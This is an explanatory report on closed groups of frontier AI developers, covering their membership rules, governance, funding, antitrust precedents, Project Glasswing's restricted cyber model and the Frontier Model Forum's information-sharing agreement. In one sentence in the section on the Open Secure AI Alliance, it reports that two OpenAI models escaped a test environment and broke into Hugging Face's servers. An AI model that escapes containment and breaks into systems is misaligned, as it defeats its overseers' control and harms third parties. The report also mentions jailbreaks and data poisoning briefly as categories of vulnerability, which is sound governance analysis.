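# Judging Closed Groups of AI Developers That Say They Exist for Safety

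## What closed AI safety groups are and why their purpose is disputed

A closed AI safety group, or closed consortium, is a group of competing AI developers whose existing members decide who else may join and who sees its work. Most of the companies involved are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They include Anthropic, which makes Claude; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Since 2023, several of them have formed or planned such groups, giving safety as the reason. Supporters believe that rivals acting together can reduce dangers that no firm can reduce alone. Critics say these groups can also shut out competitors, slow competition or head off regulation.

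### What makes a group closed

Whether a group is closed depends on whether its members control who can join and who sees its work. Members of an open standards body control neither. At the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, anyone may join a working group and read the drafts, so a small firm can object to a proposal before it is adopted. If the same firm is outside a closed consortium, it may first hear of a rule when customers ask whether it complies.

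A public commitment that a firm makes alone also differs from a consortium, because no rival has to agree to it. The firm publishes what it will do, and outsiders can compare its conduct with the text. Many firms can also sign the same text without forming a consortium. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, six governments and ten AI companies signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security" in November 2026, and it remains open to new endorsements.

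In a government-run forum, officials choose who attends and what they discuss. The White House meeting of 29 September 2026 began as such a forum. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the voluntary accord that resulted, in which the signatories agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards. If they hold those meetings without officials and choose who attends, the accord will have produced a closed consortium.

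A group can also be partly closed. When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, Silicon Republic described it as open to any organisation building advanced AI systems. But the founders set conditions for joining, and the Forum says its operating board is made up of members' representatives, so outsiders have no seat on it. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* covers a draft scale for rating jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safeguards). The Forum is taking comments on the draft from outsiders until 21 December 2026.

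### Why rivals might need to cooperate

Some dangers affect more than the company that discovers them. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had found a new theoretical method of cracking mathematical problems that encryption relies on. Banks, governments and Anthropic's competitors all use encryption, so Anthropic could not address the finding by fixing its own product. La Nación's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, an Associated Press story, reports that the US National Security Agency then announced that top AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in current use. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google joined five other technology companies in backing the government's call to upgrade. US agencies judged that the advances did not yet pose an immediate and widespread threat.

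Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that he knew of the matter and said that the companies could not yet give all the details. There is a fair case for some secrecy, because publishing a flaw before others have fixed it also informs attackers. The case for a closed consortium is weaker, because the companies here consulted government agencies and then made a public statement, which included firms that do not train frontier models.

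Pace is a harder problem. Suppose two developers both believe they would be safer if each spent three more months testing every new model. If only one does so, its customers may leave for the other, which will also have the stronger model to help build the next one. Each can foresee this, so both release on schedule and test less than they wanted, even if neither is reckless. This is the coordination problem, and senior staff at several leading developers have described their own position in these terms. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) quotes a July 2026 statement in which they acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked for government support for a global effort to slow automated AI development, which goes further than a private arrangement between their employers.

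The remedy depends on what the firms want. If each would gladly slow down provided that the others did, they mainly need assurance, meaning a promise and some way to check it. Embedded evaluators could do the checking. These are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and staff. If each firm would still prefer to race once the others had slowed, somebody must also be able to impose a penalty. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favors compulsion. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, quotes him as writing on 30 November that only a legal mandate could ensure universal compliance.

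A private group also cannot slow anyone outside it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Amodei accepted this, writing that Chinese projects would pull ahead if companies in democracies slowed by more than their lead over them. The members of a pacing agreement (an agreement between developers to slow or limit the growth of their models' capabilities) therefore have a safety reason to want limits on non-members, as well as a commercial one.

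Some in the industry doubt that coordination is necessary. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to *AI Round-Up* (2026), the law firm Fladgate's digest of September's events. Two firms have held back on their own. OpenAI cancelled the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after internal tests, and Anthropic delayed pre-training (the first large stage of training) of its next model by six weeks. These cases are decent evidence that a firm can survive a short delay while its rivals carry on, but poor evidence about a delay of a year.

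### Why the same cooperation worries others

The people who know most about the dangers of frontier AI work for the leading developers, which compete with each other and could profit from an agreement to slow down. Frontier models cost huge sums to develop. If every leading developer postpones its next model, each can delay that spending and keep selling its current model, with less risk of losing customers to a better one. A firm that delayed alone would face that risk. An agreement that solves this coordination problem could therefore also work as a cartel, a group of rivals that restricts supply for its members' benefit, even if it did improve safety. The agreement might not be profitable in practice, because members would also give up whatever their next models would have earned.

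Developers can also profit from limits on their rivals. David Sacks, co-chair of the US president's science and technology council, called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. He argued that audits and risk assessments impose fixed costs that a large developer with a single family of models can absorb but the makers of many small custom models cannot. The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* similarly argues that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, unlike startups and open-source developers, already employ the lawyers and security teams that a heavy certification process would require. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US antitrust agencies, has warned that asking for both regulation and relief from antitrust law could look like "moat digging".

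The leading firms do face commercial pressure. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models, which customers can run on their own infrastructure and modify, trail the leading closed American models by just over four months. Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, told the same outlet that he thinks many of the safety views are "very genuinely held", and that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper alternatives. An executive can sincerely worry about safety and also want to protect the firm from competitors, so sincerity does little to settle the dispute. A burden on open-weight developers doesn't prove bad faith either, since safety advocates have long warned that users can customise downloadable models until few guardrails remain.

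Another suspicion is that private groups exist to keep governments away. Berkowitz suggested in September that putting safety publicly ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private standards body, but they first wanted one with federal oversight, according to a report by the news outlet The Information relayed in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. Firms whose only aim was to escape oversight would have had little reason to ask for it, though a firm may also welcome an overseer that it has helped to design. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), published by the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, cites a less sinister explanation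 from a person who had taken part in the Frontier Model Forum's work. This person said that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new body because they need some answer to public worry about risk.

Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, is the law against agreements and conduct that restrict competition. Its basic idea is that each firm should decide for itself what to make, what to charge and when to release it, because customers are protected by being able to switch to a rival that decides differently. When rivals decide together, that protection weakens, even if their products stay separate and their reasons are good. The law does not treat all contact between competitors as suspect. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 statement by the US agencies that properly designed sharing of technical data on cyber threats was unlikely to raise concern,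 and contrasts such data with information about prices, output or strategic plans. An agreement to slow down is much harder to classify. In November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* asked its contributors whether a coordinated rollout of new capabilities is ordinary safety cooperation or conduct that needs special protection.

### Events from July 2023 to December 2026

- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum. Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* lists its goals, among them safety research, best practices and sharing knowledge with governments, academics and the public.
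- 14 July 2026: Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for frontier AI. His model, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, explain, was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for slower growth in capabilities and coordination among developers. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis all endorsed its direction within nine hours.
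- 15 September 2026: OpenAI announced that the biggest AI companies were working on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).
- 18 September 2026: Four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging an illegal agreement to slow down. They do not object to any of the companies slowing on its own.
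- 24 September 2026: The Information reported a tentative name for the planned body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and a hoped-for launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.
- September 2026: News emerged that OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a binding agreement to stress-test each other's commercial models.
- 29 September 2026: Technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NDTV Profit, in *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026), named them as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI.
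- November 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere were among the ten companies that signed the Paris call. Google and Meta did not sign.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei published a second essay, and Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Two days later Axios counted no new laws since the first essay.
- 4 December 2026: King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles for AI before executives from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the industry-backed guidelines are not meant to shape a future regulatory system.

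The table sets the three private arrangements beside the two main contrast cases. Only the Forum is both private and in operation.

| Group | Members or signatories | Stated purpose | Status in December 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Founders: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Best practices, research and information sharing on frontier safety | Existing | Frontier Model Forum; Campus Technology |
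| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planners: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Standards for testing before release, incident reporting and certifying auditors | Planned; name and launch date reported only | Stan; The Straits Times |
| OpenAI–Anthropic cross-testing | OpenAI, Anthropic | Finding weaknesses in each other's commercial models | Reported negotiations only | Fladgate |
| White House Accord (government-convened) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | Regular meetings, safety standards, internal controls and outside audits | Existing; voluntary, with no formal enforcement | Baker Botts; NDTV Profit |
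| Paris call (public commitment) | Six governments and ten companies | Some independent testing, early warnings and shutdown when systems go wrong | Existing; open to new endorsements | BetaKit |

### The order of the assessment

An assessment of one of these groups should begin with who its members are and who makes its decisions, because a rule that three market leaders write for themselves has different effects from one that their smaller rivals helped write. The next question is what the members exchange, since they can share both reports of software flaws and release schedules at the same meeting. After that comes whether the arrangement is lawful, and only then whether an exemption from antitrust law is justified, because lawful conduct needs no exemption. Motive comes later because the best evidence of it is conduct, such as what the members gave up and whom their rules burdened. The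 final question is what would make the group accountable to outsiders. This is important even when the motives are good, because members can change their minds and outsiders may have no way of finding out.

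## Who may join, who decides and who pays

Outsiders can learn a good deal about who controls a closed consortium from its documents, often without the group's help. The most useful are its charter and bylaws, list of directors, tax return and accounts.

### How to read a group's documents

A group's legal form affects whose interests it may serve. In the US, a nonprofit under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code must have a charitable, educational or similar purpose. Section 501(c)(6) covers business leagues, such as trade associations and chambers of commerce, which promote the common business interests of their members. A business league can do work that benefits everyone, but its legal form doesn't require it to put the public ahead of the industry. It can also lobby more freely than a charity.

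The charter is the document that founders file to create the organisation, and the bylaws are its internal rules. Together they should show who elects the directors, who admits and expels members, what majority each decision needs and who can rewrite the rules. The meaning of "member" is also worth checking, because some organisations use the word only as a courtesy to donors, who get no vote.

Voting rules matter a great deal in a small group. In a group of six firms with one vote each, an applicant needs four votes if admission requires a simple majority, but any one rival can keep it out if admission must be unanimous. Even under simple majority, three firms that vote together can block every proposal.

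Most American nonprofits file a tax return called Form 990 each year, which the public has a right to inspect. It lists revenue, the pay of senior staff, the number of voting directors and whether the group has a conflict-of-interest policy. It also lists the number of "independent" directors, but the test is mainly whether a director takes pay from the nonprofit or does business with it, so an employee of a firm that pays membership fees can count as independent. The public copy usually leaves out contributors' names, so a reader may not learn which firm supplied most of the group's income. This matters because a member that pays most of the bills can get its way by threatening to leave.

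### The Frontier Model Forum's board and money

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, the Forum is a 501(c)(6) business league funded by its members' fees, and it does not lobby. At the end of 2025 it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one employee from each firm. Four held policy or public affairs jobs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. People in these jobs can commit a company to a public position, but their titles don't suggest that they decide when to release a model. A board resolution is therefore weaker evidence of what a developer will do than a decision by the people who run its training and releases.

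The six seats also represent fewer than six separate interests. Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, according to *The “Safety” Cartel*, an aicentral newsletter with no named author, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic. An OpenAI competitor that wanted to join would face two directors whose employers gain when OpenAI does well.

The Frontier Model Forum's founding statement, *Our purpose*, promised an advisory board of people from diverse backgrounds to help guide strategy. The Forum's *Our mission* page still included that promise in September 2024, but the Forum had removed it by September 2026, and its 2025 annual report lists no advisory board. The Forum does consult outsiders in other ways, such as meeting with biosafety experts every two months. Those experts can improve a document, but they have no formal power to stop the board from acting.

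The Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. If the six firms paid equally, each would have paid $500,000 in 2025. In one year 55% of spending went to programmes, and in the other 61%, with most of the rest going to administration. An organisation of this size can publish guidance and run meetings, but it could hardly test frontier models without borrowing its members' staff and computers.

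A separate $12 million initiative, the AI Safety Fund, pays for research. It began in late 2023 with money from the Forum's four founders and from philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grantee, SecureBio, built a 322-question test that measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot virology experiments. Regulators and academics can use the test, as can the companies, so at least part of the fund's output is useful to people outside the group.

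Control of the fund has moved closer to the companies, however. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, managed it at first. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over, so a trade body of AI developers now chooses which researchers receive money to study the dangers of AI models, including those its members sell. The report contains no sign that the Forum has misused this position, and Meridian's closure explains the change. But a researcher who hopes for another grant now has more reason to avoid embarrassing a member.

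The annual report and the membership page leave out several facts that a regulator or an applicant would want, including the board's voting rules, each firm's fee, the minutes of meetings and whether the Forum has ever turned an applicant away. Form 990 should contain some information about pay and conflicts of interest. An outsider would have to ask the Forum for the rest.

### What an entry rule should show

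The Frontier Model Forum has three entry criteria: frontier capability, a track record of safety and a willingness to contribute. Its *Membership* sets out the evidence the Forum wants for each.

An applicant must have the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. This standard rises as the field advances but lags it by about a year, which is fairly generous. If open-weight models trail the leaders by about four months, as Mozilla estimates, the best open-weight developers should meet it. But the Forum allows comparison on "conventional performance benchmarks or high-risk capability assessments" without naming any, so whoever judges an application has some freedom to choose them.

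On safety, an applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose public safety and societal risks, and publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing them. It must have review processes that can delay or suspend a release, and it must support safety research, including evaluations by third parties. Willingness to contribute means taking part in the Forum's activities and helping to fund its safety work for at least three years. The page gives an email address for inquiries, but not who judges applications, when applicants will get an answer or whether they can appeal. Since members' representatives oversee the Forum, an applicant should probably assume that its competitors make the final decision.

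A group's entry rule is easier to defend if it meets four conditions. It should be based on the danger the group exists to reduce. A firm should be able to tell in advance whether it qualifies. Someone other than a rival should apply the rule, and a rejected firm should be able to appeal to someone who didn't make the first decision. The table applies these conditions to three possible rules.

| Entry rule | Tied to the danger? | Measurable in advance? | Applied by someone other than a rival? | Open to appeal? |
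|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Partly | Yes | Easy to arrange, since an auditor can check the records | Easy to arrange, since the dispute is about a number |
| "Proven commitment to safety" | Yes, in aim | Only if the rule names the evidence | Possible, but the judge needs expertise | Difficult without written criteria |
| Invitation only | Depends on the reason for each invitation | No | No, if members choose the guests | No |

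Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a standard language model, engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, then multiplying the result by six. A model with 200 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 200 billion × 15 trillion operations, or 1.8 × 10²⁵. Its developer would know before training began that the model would pass a threshold of 10²⁵ operations but not one of 10²⁶. The European Union's AI Act presumes that models above the lower threshold pose systemic risk.

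A compute threshold is only loosely connected to danger. A firm can copy part of a model's capability with relatively little compute through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, so a firm well below the threshold might have a dangerous model. A firm above the threshold might also have used its compute badly and ended up with a weak model.

The Forum's membership page uses the phrase "proven commitment to safety", which describes what a safety group should care about, but two honest judges could disagree about who has it. The Forum reduces this problem by including evidence that an outsider can check, such as whether a firm has published guidelines or opened its models to third-party evaluation. A new developer is still at a disadvantage, since it can't have a record of reviewing frontier models before it has built one. The Forum could fix this by accepting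 a plan that an outside assessor has examined instead of a record.

An invitation-only rule fails most of the conditions. Its one good use is in an emergency, when the people who find a flaw may need to reach whoever can fix it that same day and an application process would delay them. That justifies inviting only a few members to deal with a particular problem, but it's a poor reason to keep the group closed a year later.

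How much a high membership threshold hurts small developers depends on what membership brings. The threshold spares them expense if members mainly take on testing duties, but it shuts them out of real benefits if members get early warnings, a role in writing standards or a better model.

### How rivals have misused standards bodies

Courts have dealt with similar problems in older industries. The US Supreme Court considered one in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982). Many states and cities had written the society's boiler safety code into law. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low, but was starting to lose business to a small firm, Hydrolevel. A vice president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the society's subcommittee for that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman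 helped draft a question to the society about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the chairman then drafted the reply. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen used the reply to tell customers that Hydrolevel's product broke the code.

The society argued that it had not approved the scheme or gained from it, but the Court held it liable because its volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. A standards body therefore has a strong financial reason to check how its members use its name.

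*Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a body that was much easier to join. The National Fire Protection Association publishes a widely adopted electrical code, and in 1980 its members voted on whether the code should permit plastic conduit, a tubing that protects wires in buildings. Before the vote, steel conduit makers recruited 230 people to join and vote against the proposal, which lost by 394 votes to 390. A plastic conduit maker appealed to the association's board, which rejected the appeal because the steel group had circumvented the rules without breaking them.

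The steel producer argued in court that, because so many local governments adopt the code, it was trying to influence government, which antitrust law generally permits. The Supreme Court rejected this defence. It recognised that private standards can help competition, but only if the body relies on objective expert judgment and has procedures that keep members with a financial interest from biasing the result. Open membership had let the steel companies exert their influence, so a group that wants to avoid capture needs other safeguards too.

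A group can also hurt a rival by expelling it. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), a buying cooperative of about 100 office supply retailers expelled a member without notice, a hearing or an explanation. The expelled firm asked the Court to apply the per se rule, which condemns certain agreements between rivals without inquiry into their effects. The Court refused, saying it would apply that rule to such an expulsion only if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something firms need to compete. Otherwise, a court should weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, under the rule of reason. The Court also held that the lack of a hearing alone didn't make the expulsion illegal.

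An excluded AI developer can't win an antitrust case just by showing that a consortium treated it unfairly. It has to show that the exclusion harms competition, which is much easier if membership provides something the developer can't get elsewhere.

### Project Glasswing and the value of membership

Project Glasswing brought its members that kind of benefit. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026, giving members access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the security company CrowdStrike. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage, about 33 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue.

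Anthropic alone controls the model and decides who may use it, so Glasswing isn't a closed consortium in the strict sense. But several partners compete with one another, and Google competes with Anthropic.

The security case for restricting access is strong. By launch, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. An attacker with the same model could have found many of the same flaws before anyone had patched them. Anthropic also thought its lead was temporary, and its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

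Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the total comes from Anthropic, which surveyed a limited number of partners and believes the true impact is at least five times higher. The total counts flaws found, not fixed, and Anthropic has described verifying, disclosing and patching them as the bottleneck. The figure is good evidence that restricted access helped defenders, but it doesn't establish that about 50 organisations was the right number to start with.

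In April 2026, Madhavi Singh argued in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that Glasswing risked breaking Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. She was mainly concerned that sharing technical data and best practices in private could lead some of the world's most powerful firms to align their behaviour in the market, and that shutting everyone else out could amount to a group boycott. She pointed out that Google could use the model to secure its browser while smaller competitors waited, and that CrowdStrike had access that smaller security firms lacked. She also found it unclear how anyone had decided which companies counted as critical infrastructure.

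Singh's point about the head start is convincing. Browser makers and cloud providers sell security as part of their products, so a partner that fixes its own product gains a commercial advantage even if it uses the model exactly as Anthropic intended. Her boycott argument is weaker, because Section 1 requires an agreement and a single company is usually free to choose its customers. She calls Glasswing a clear case of concerted action but doesn't show that the partners had any say over who was left out, though Anthropic said in June that it had expanded the project after close collaboration with them. Her case would be much stronger if emails showed that partners had asked Anthropic to reject a competitor.

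Anthropic has since opened access considerably. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It looked for partners for whom a successful attack on their code would be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. On 6 October it merged Glasswing into a programme with published criteria and three tiers, described in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026).

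The table combines the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as they stood in December, with a test of the company's model Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave the model five attempts at each of 10 simulated cyber operations, with the safeguards set for different levels of access.

| Access | Who can apply | Target for a decision | Approved users | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
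| No verification | No application needed | None | No limit from the programme | 0 of 50 |
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Two days | No default limit | 4 of 50 |
| Red Team | Organisations | Two weeks, currently longer | Up to 75 | 34 of 50 |
| Specialized | Organisations, with US government involvement in the review | No set target | Up to 25 | No result reported by Help Net Security |

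In the test, an unverified customer completed none of the tasks because the safeguards blocked every attempt at the first prompt, while a customer with Red Team access met no blocks and completed 68% of the tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a similar restriction. Only vetted organisations can use Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, the version with safeguards for general use. They pay $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, about a third of the price of Mythos Preview.

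These terms answer much of Singh's complaint about unclear criteria. A small security testing firm can qualify for Red Team access if it has been a registered business for at least a year, has two testers with recognised certificates and can supply evidence of recent work and public information about its services. Anthropic still decides, though. A firm that it turns down can reapply after seven days, but this is less than an appeal because Anthropic also decides the new application. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

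Two of the terms deserve a competition regulator's attention. First, existing Glasswing members moved to the Specialized tier without fresh approval for models they already used, while a newcomer has to identify work that it can't do with Red Team access. Second, security firms need separate permission to use the models for clients, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. Both terms have sensible security reasons, but early partners have entered the tier more easily, and the companies that depend most on serving clients face the most paperwork.

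When Anthropic launched Glasswing, it suggested that an independent third-party body might eventually be the ideal organisation to run it. Eight months later Anthropic still ran the programme itself, although it now vets applicants for the top tier with the US government. Applying *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* to Glasswing would mean asking whether outsiders had a real substitute for Anthropic's model. In April they may not have had one. By late 2026 OpenAI had a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, so it is now harder to argue that firms can't compete without Anthropic's permission.

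### The case for small groups and the objections to them

Secrecy is the best reason to keep a group small. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of leaking a dangerous finding, independently of the others. With six members, the chance of at least one leak is about 6%. With 120 members, it is about 70%. Real organisations differ in how careful they are, and a group can limit who sees each report, but the risk still grows quickly as members are added.

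Small groups can also build trust more easily. A company is more likely to admit an embarrassing failure to five people it knows than to a hundred organisations that include its customers. This helps with safety, but cartels also need trust between competitors, so regulators should not automatically welcome it.

The claim that small groups move faster has less support. The Forum's members took from July 2023 to March 2025 to sign their agreement on sharing information about threats, though there were never more than six. Speed seems to depend at least as much on how sensitive the subject is and how badly the members want a result as on group size.

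Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, has made the best-known objection. In September 2026 he accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. According to The Straits Times, he said that AI does need guardrails and that the dispute is about "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect. Two days later, he told a Toronto investment summit that Amodei's call for looser antitrust restrictions should raise red flags (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*). He wants the public and governments to find the solutions, in consultation with industry.

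Most of what Gomez describes is closer to regulatory capture than to a cartel, but his complaint about participation is fair. Cohere would have to live with standards that three larger competitors wrote, and its signature on the Paris call suggests it doesn't object to safety commitments in general. Cohere also benefits when customers distrust the leading American developers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to ban foreign access to its most advanced models, and Anthropic temporarily withdrew them from everyone. Cohere then received a "huge number" of inquiries, according to BetaKit's *Did the Anthropic model ban prove Cohere is right about sovereign AI?*.

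Meta objects to joint standards altogether. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), it believes that each company should take responsibility for the safety of its own products, without a private or public body in charge. Yet Meta has a seat on the Frontier Model Forum's board and signed the White House Accord, so it may object only to a body with the power to judge its models. Meta has an obvious commercial interest in avoiding such a body, particularly if Google, OpenAI and Anthropic run it.

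The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could become such a body. ETV Bharat, citing The Information, reported in September that the three companies expected it to operate independently of government. They had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI policy, to be its chief executive, and Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House science office, as another possible leader. But if the three companies recruit the chief executive, they could presumably also replace that person, which would make the chief executive less independent of them than of the government. Before treating the authority as neutral, an outsider would want to know who can dismiss the chief executive and whether a fourth developer could join with equal votes.

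### What a more open group costs

The Open Secure AI Alliance has taken the opposite approach to membership. It launched on 27 July 2026 with about two dozen organisations and had more than 120 just over a week later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). At that rate, it can't be examining applicants very closely. Members include Adobe, Intel, Visa and the investment company BlackRock, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had not joined by early August.

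The alliance's first proposal was the Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE. Organisations would report security incidents, misbehaving AI agents and near misses through a confidential channel. The alliance would analyse the reports, notify anyone affected and look for safeguards that kept failing across its members. The Linux Foundation published the proposal for public comment.

A company may hesitate to describe an unpatched weakness to a body with more than 120 members, so SAFE needs a confidential channel. Somebody has to run that channel and decide what to pass on, and the members must trust them. Although the alliance has open membership, it would need a small inner group for this work, much like the ones that critics of closed consortia worry about.

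The larger problem is that the alliance lacks knowledge held by developers outside it. It formed after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI, which knew most about how that happened, isn't a member. Members of an exchange that lacks the three leading developers can learn a lot about how AI agents fail in ordinary businesses, but they will learn less about new models that only their developers have tested, unless those developers agree to report.

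The alliance also has commercial interests. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting of SAFE. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers of every size, so it gains from a market with many of them. Hugging Face and Red Hat build their businesses around open models or open-source software, and Cisco and CrowdStrike sell security products. All five would probably benefit from rules that spread AI widely and require companies to secure it. Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike were also launch partners in Project Glasswing, so they have benefited from restricted access while promoting an open alternative.

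The members that write the first draft will usually have more influence than those that comment on it, even if the commenters outnumber them. *Allied Tube* shows that a company with enough allies can also fill an open group with friendly votes. The alliance would be harder to capture if it published its voting rules and limited how many votes related companies could cast. The Forum's members decide who gets in, and the most useful change there would be to give that decision to someone else.

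## What members tell one another

A consortium with a fair entry rule can still harm competition through what its members discuss. Customers benefit when rivals warn each other about an attack, but they may be harmed if rivals also share their release schedules. The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is the main working example of such sharing among the leading developers.

### The agreement of March 2025

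All of the Forum's members signed the agreement, which is voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in a model's training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. Members can share the identities of suspected attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave.
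- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, attacking computer networks or operating without human control.

Only the six member firms receive the information. They may use it for nine purposes, including detecting threats, evaluating models, fixing their own vulnerabilities and doing safety research, according to the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. The Forum doesn't explain in its public updates whether every report goes to all six firms or the sender can choose who sees it.

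Governments are not party to the agreement. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that many frontier developers have their own voluntary channels to the US government, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models. His testimony, *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), recommended strengthening such channels instead of creating new ones. A month earlier, the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments itself. It also planned to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. A small company that builds products on these models would have to wait for whatever the Forum chose to publish.

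Little has been published about how members use the agreement. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had shared information, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use prompts", which are questions that either a legitimate scientist or an attacker might ask. In May, it added that the exchange had led to concrete safety and security improvements across the member firms. It did not give the number of reports or an example of a warning that had averted a danger.

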